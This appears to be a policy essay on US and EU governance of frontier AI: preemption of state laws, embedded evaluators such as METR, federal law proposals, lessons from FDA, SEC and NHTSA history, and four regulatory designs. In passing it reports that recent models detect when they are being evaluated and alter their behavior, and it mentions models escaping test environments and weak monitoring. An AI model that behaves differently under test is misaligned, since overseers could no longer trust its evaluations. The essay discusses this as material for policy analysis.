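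The White House has tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge them, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News that the country needs one policy, "not a 50-state patchwork of laws". The March proposal also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make AI rules, according to PJ Media (2026), a conservative opinion site.

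An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable in principle, since a developer releases the same model in every state. It is weaker against these two laws because they apply to similar companies and require similar documents. If Congress overrode them without imposing duties of its own, no American law would then require the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

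### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the closest outside scrutiny of frontier AI in the United States now comes from private organizations. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

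OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask a group to delay its report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic may well be right, and a safety evaluator would not want to speed them up either, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it.

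METR has also used its position to criticize Anthropic. In October it reviewed the company's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, but it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

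METR lacks the legal power that bank examiners have. A bank cannot choose its examiners or limit what they may inspect, and the examiners' agency can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them, and a developer that dislikes outside scrutiny can decline to sign any agreement.

### Proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed several statutes to replace these arrangements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to De Mooy, it would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and would use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report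 of a serious incident.

Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would give oversight to a civilian agency instead of the NSA, the June order's choice. Nolan reports Trahan's argument that governing AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Officials there would still need classified help to judge cyber capabilities, but they could publish their procedures and explain their decisions more easily than an intelligence agency can. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Such a law would have let the government act on Fable within a day but required it to explain its decision afterward.

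Companies have made proposals too. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

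David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point about fixed costs, because a mandatory risk assessment would burden a company with a hundred employees much more than it would burden Anthropic. But no policy has changed yet, and Amodei made the proposal in public, where competitors can attack it. The secret federal framework is more open to the same accusation, since leading companies edited a draft that most of their competitors have never seen. Some of Amodei's measures would also burden Anthropic heavily, since the waiting period and the power to block training would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model. The burden on smaller developers would depend on which of them Congress counted as frontier laboratories.

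## What do the three histories predict for frontier AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Whatever Congress does with these proposals, officials will have to judge frontier models with few settled criteria for some time. The FDA, the market regulators and NHTSA were once in the same position with new products, and their experience supports several predictions.

### Five predictions

| Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
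|---|---|
| Duties to report will come years before any duty to keep a model's risk below a stated level | The EU or the United States adopts such a limit before 2029 |
| The first published decision on a frontier model will supply the tests for later ones | Most of the next five decisions use different tests |
| Official criteria will come mainly from developers' own safety documents | The first EU standard on systemic risk relies mainly on tests that no large developer had published |
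| A serious accident will bring enforcement within months, but a general rule within two years only if a draft already exists | Officials start a rule after an accident and finish it within two years |
| Guidance and executive orders on AI will not outlast the government that issued them | The next president from another party leaves Executive Order 14409 largely intact for a year |

Self-driving cars best support the prediction that reporting rules come before performance standards. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 and still has no standard for how well a car must drive. The other two histories count against the prediction, because the FDA asks for evidence of performance before a product goes on sale, and the SEC's 2010 rule required brokers to have working controls from the start. Reporting probably comes first when companies can launch without permission and nobody agrees on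 how to measure good performance. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). The EU's Code of Practice and the laws in California and New York now set deadlines for reporting incidents but don't set an acceptable level of risk. The EU's AI Act imposed duties to report and to mitigate at the same time, but only the reporting duty has definite content.

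The second prediction comes mostly from medical software. The FDA's decision on the stroke program ContaCT created a device type, and dozens of later programs descend from it. The SEC's order against Knight Capital also influenced other brokers, but less completely, because later settlements dealt with failures that were not at issue in Knight's case. NHTSA's history is a counterexample, since its first Autopilot investigation found no defect and a later one led to a very large recall.

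A first case can become a template only if outsiders know how officials decided it, so the American cases of 2026 cannot serve as templates. After the government had restricted models and then let companies release them again, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release." The European Commission will provide a better test of whether first cases become templates if it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic and publishes the reasons for its decisions.

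California's law and the EU's Code rely heavily on companies' own safety documents. The histories suggest that officials will keep borrowing from companies when they write their own tests. CFTC staff cited the futures industry's best practices when they presented the Risk Principles, and the FDA holds device makers to the protocols they drafted for updating their devices. But the safety assessments that carmakers voluntarily published never became a standard, and Britain based its test for self-driving cars on the law for human drivers. The clearest exception in American AI policy is the classified cyber test, which officials must develop themselves under the June order.

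The EU, California and New York all passed AI laws before any AI disaster had happened. Accidents, meanwhile, often fail to produce binding rules. The Therac-25 deaths led only to nonbinding guidance, and the CFTC began work on automated trading after Knight's accident but dropped its detailed rule. The SEC did adopt a rule within six months of the Flash Crash, but it had proposed the rule in January, before the crash. Carpenter and Ezell describe how US drug law moved from removing bad drugs after sale, under a 1906 law, to reviewing them before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Crises contributed to these changes, but so did progress in pharmacology and statistics, which gave officials something to require. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission sent formal questions within three months. No new general rule has followed so far, which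 is consistent with the prediction that accidents often fail to produce rules, but the attack is too recent for this to count for much.

The history of Executive Order 14110 supports the last prediction, since President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). More formal arrangements can change too. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that US officials tightened their framework for designating systemically important financial institutions in 2023 and proposed partly undoing the change in 2026. By contrast, the FDA's draft policy on software survived two changes of party in the White House, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order survived one, though in a lighter form. Guidance can evidently last for decades if nobody powerful dislikes it. AI policy can also change without an election. The administration that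 revoked Biden's order was restricting models seventeen months later.

### What twenty releases can show

These predictions assume that AI regulators will learn from cases as their predecessors did, but AI regulators will have far fewer cases. If every case has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As in the calculation for British roads, that chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is therefore still plausible after *n* cases without a serious failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

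If 1,000 medical devices had gone without a serious failure, a regulator could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.3 percent. After 20 model releases without one, the rate could still be as high as about 14 percent at the same confidence level. A regulator that saw ten releases a year would need a century without a serious failure to bring that limit down to 0.3 percent.

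The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, all have the same failure rate, and resemble future cases, and that someone would notice every failure. Medical devices do not fully meet these assumptions, since one program's success at finding broken wrists is poor evidence of how well another reads heart scans. Frontier models meet them less well. A developer often trains successive models by similar methods, so 20 releases may share a hidden flaw and provide less evidence than 20 independent cases. Each new model may also be able to do harm that earlier ones could not. Tests may miss failures too, because recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, as Rost (2026) reports in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

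A single model with millions of users produces a lot of evidence about common harms. If it gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a billion conversations will contain about 100,000 examples, and researchers can measure the rate precisely. Evidence about a rare harm depends on the number of real opportunities for it to happen. Suppose that in one year 30 people with the skill and the intention to make a dangerous virus ask a model for help, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, each attempt could still have a 10 percent chance of success, however many people used the model for other things. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so millions of safe conversations are weak evidence of safety once somebody has found a jailbreak that works on every copy.

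Regulators use cases to work out criteria as well as to estimate failure rates, and working out criteria takes far fewer cases. The FDA used a single application to decide what to require of stroke-alert software. An AI regulator could learn from only 20 releases which tests to demand and which excuses to reject, but not how often approved models would fail.

The other reply is to count smaller failures that tend to come before large ones. Drug regulators do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumors shrink, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of incident reports improving later decisions. Reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Reports of medical devices that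 failed on patients of some races led to new guidelines on whom makers should include in trials. AI regulators could study each case in which a model escapes a test environment or is stolen. But tumor size is useful only because it is related to survival, and nobody yet knows which small AI failures come before a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider this lack of established indicators one of the two greatest obstacles to approving frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs.

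### A technology that changes within months

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, mostly in software, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

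At that rate, the horizon would grow by about a fifth during a 30-day government review, sevenfold in the ten months that the SEC took to adopt its market access rule, and about ten-thousandfold in the four years that the average US rule took in the auditors' sample. The last figure is not a forecast, since the trend may not continue for that long. But a rule tied to what models can do today could be out of date well before it took effect.

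The pace at which the time horizon grows is better established than its length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Regulators should therefore be cautious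 about inferring danger directly from a benchmark. But even if the horizon doubled half as fast as METR estimates, it would still grow about a hundredfold in four years.

Technical change can also undermine the way a law identifies dangerous models. Caputo points out that the AI Act and Biden's order both set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training. At the time, developers were improving models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. They have since made large gains by having models reason for longer before they answer, and training thresholds may not capture those gains.

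A regulator can adapt by tying requirements to capability instead of fixing them on a date. Mehta proposes safety buffers modeled on bank capital rules, under which a company must do more testing and accept tighter limits as its models become more capable, independent and widely connected. Testing would count for more when outsiders had better access. In Mehta's example, an hour with full access to a model's internal workings counts as much as five hours through the public interface. Mehta offers these weights only as placeholders, and an agency adopting the scheme would still have to decide how many hours are enough.

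### Recalls, internal use, many purposes and secrecy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable in itself. It is similarly useful to see where recalls would fail for AI. Tesla could repair its cars with an update, but a developer cannot take back a model that thieves have copied or instructions that a model has already given to a terrorist. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of misuse, while an unreleased model is worth stealing. They also warn that if regulators proceed by trial and error, the worst failures may be hard to recover from.

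This objection applies only to some models and some harms. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than any carmaker can recall a car, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June. Drugs and cars also cause deaths that no recall can reverse. Regulators have the strongest case for acting before release where one failure could be enormous or where copies of the model are out of the developer's control, because learning from experience is most dangerous there.

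Oversight that begins at release may come too late, because companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Mehta argues that this internal use is among the least regulated parts of the business. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled suggests that internal use can have large effects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

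In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from a rough calculation that the effect on Anthropic's researchers must be much larger than twofold. Progress also depends on computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, research has to deliver improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, their work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

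Algorithmic trading is a better precedent for the internal use of AI models than medical devices or cars are. Knight never sold its router, but the SEC still required the firm to check orders immediately before sending them to the market. An AI regulator could similarly require controls wherever a company's internal models can reach the internet. Such controls might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. They would not restrict a model that speeds up research without using the internet, so a regulator would need company reports or on-site inspectors to oversee that use.

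A model can serve so many purposes that it is hard to say what a regulator should approve. A drug is one molecule with a stated use, but other companies can change what a model is able to do by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. Weidinger and colleagues add that it is difficult to decide what to measure because developers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI open, and that a model can give different answers to the same question. Regulators can reduce the problem by dividing the work. The FDA can judge a medical product built on a general model, while the AI Office concentrates on the four dangers that the EU's Code always covers. That arrangement could still miss a harm that comes from combining several systems.

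The secrecy in frontier AI differs from that in the earlier cases mainly in degree. The FDA's files are confidential, and the SEC negotiates settlements in private, but officials at both agencies can usually see the evidence themselves. In frontier AI, some of the best evidence is available only to private evaluators, who need the developer's consent to see it. When Anthropic redacted evidence from its report, METR kept the right to say so, and to say whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

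Some secrecy is justified, but its record is mixed. Hatz cites Ord's finding that spies undermined security at the American atomic bomb project, and Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Disclosure has limits too. Rost argues that it works well for a simple program whose owner is hiding how it works, but not for a model that behaves differently during a test. For such a model, a regulator would need better tests as well as more documents.

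### Four designs

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy frontier AI safely. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and the law would become more specific as knowledge improved. Some requirements could be detailed rules from the start. Starting with principles avoids fixing weak criteria too early, and the planned move to rules would keep the criteria from staying scattered across individual decisions.

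The approach would give developers less certainty and require a great deal of government supervision. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The AI Office has a tiny fraction of that number, although it oversees far fewer companies. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The SEC's settlements support the assumption about regulators, since officials could explain what Knight should have done but never set a limit on order size for all brokers. OpenAI could plausibly cope with the uncertainty, but a start-up may not survive a long wait for answers. The bigger weakness is that nothing forces regulators to move from principles to rules, and they have relied on "reasonably designed" trading controls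 since 2010.

Requiring approval before release would give officials the evidence they need when companies have the most reason to supply it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that requiring approval makes oversight more consistent than today's "whack-a-mole approach", and that rich technology companies can treat fines as a budget item. A company that needed approval could not treat a refusal that way. Under accumulated practice, agencies often act only after harm, and they choose which companies to pursue. Approval would also reduce both of these faults.

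An approval system would also bring delay. Stern found that the first device of its kind waited an extra 7.2 months at the FDA, long enough for METR's time horizon to double twice. Carpenter's earlier model of the FDA implies that companies the regulator already knows would probably get through sooner, even if officials were impartial. A review at release would miss companies' internal use of their models, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs should need approval as well. They do not recommend adopting the system now and suggest that the conditions for it may not yet exist, because regulators lack good tests and cannot always tell when a company is developing a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval but also calls for groundwork before regulators apply it to frontier models.

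A regulator might try to shorten the wait by approving models early and asking for more studies later, but companies may not do those studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments for further studies.

Outside audits address the problem that companies control the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts secure access to models, internal records and staff, and having them examine a company's internal use of AI as well as its products. It describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second, which relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors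 could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Audits would help expose incomplete reports like Cruise's. But auditors would be a new group of experts whom companies could influence, especially if companies choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, disclosure of financial ties and a body that supervises the auditors. A regulator would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and so what to do when an auditor reports that a filter fails 1 percent of the time.

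The last design would make guidance expire after a set period unless the agency turned it into a binding rule. Cortez advises that warnings should lead quickly to binding action, and this design would set a deadline for that action. With a two-year limit, the FDA's 1987 draft on software would have lapsed in 1989 instead of remaining in place until 2005. The limit would correct entrenchment more directly than the other designs. A new government could still reverse guidance early, but the limit would push agencies toward rules, which are harder to reverse.

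Two years is less than the average time US rules took, so an agency might rush out a bad rule, or reissue the same guidance under a new title. If it missed the deadline, companies would be left with only the open-ended statute. A more workable version would let guidance continue if the agency had proposed a rule by the deadline, and end it if the agency then failed to finish within another fixed period. Even two years is long for frontier AI, because METR's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in that time at the present pace. Brundage and colleagues suggest a better trigger for audits, in which a finding lapses automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true. Guidance could work the same way. If officials had accepted a virus filter on the assumption that the model could not help an expert, their guidance would lapse as soon as a test showed that the model could.
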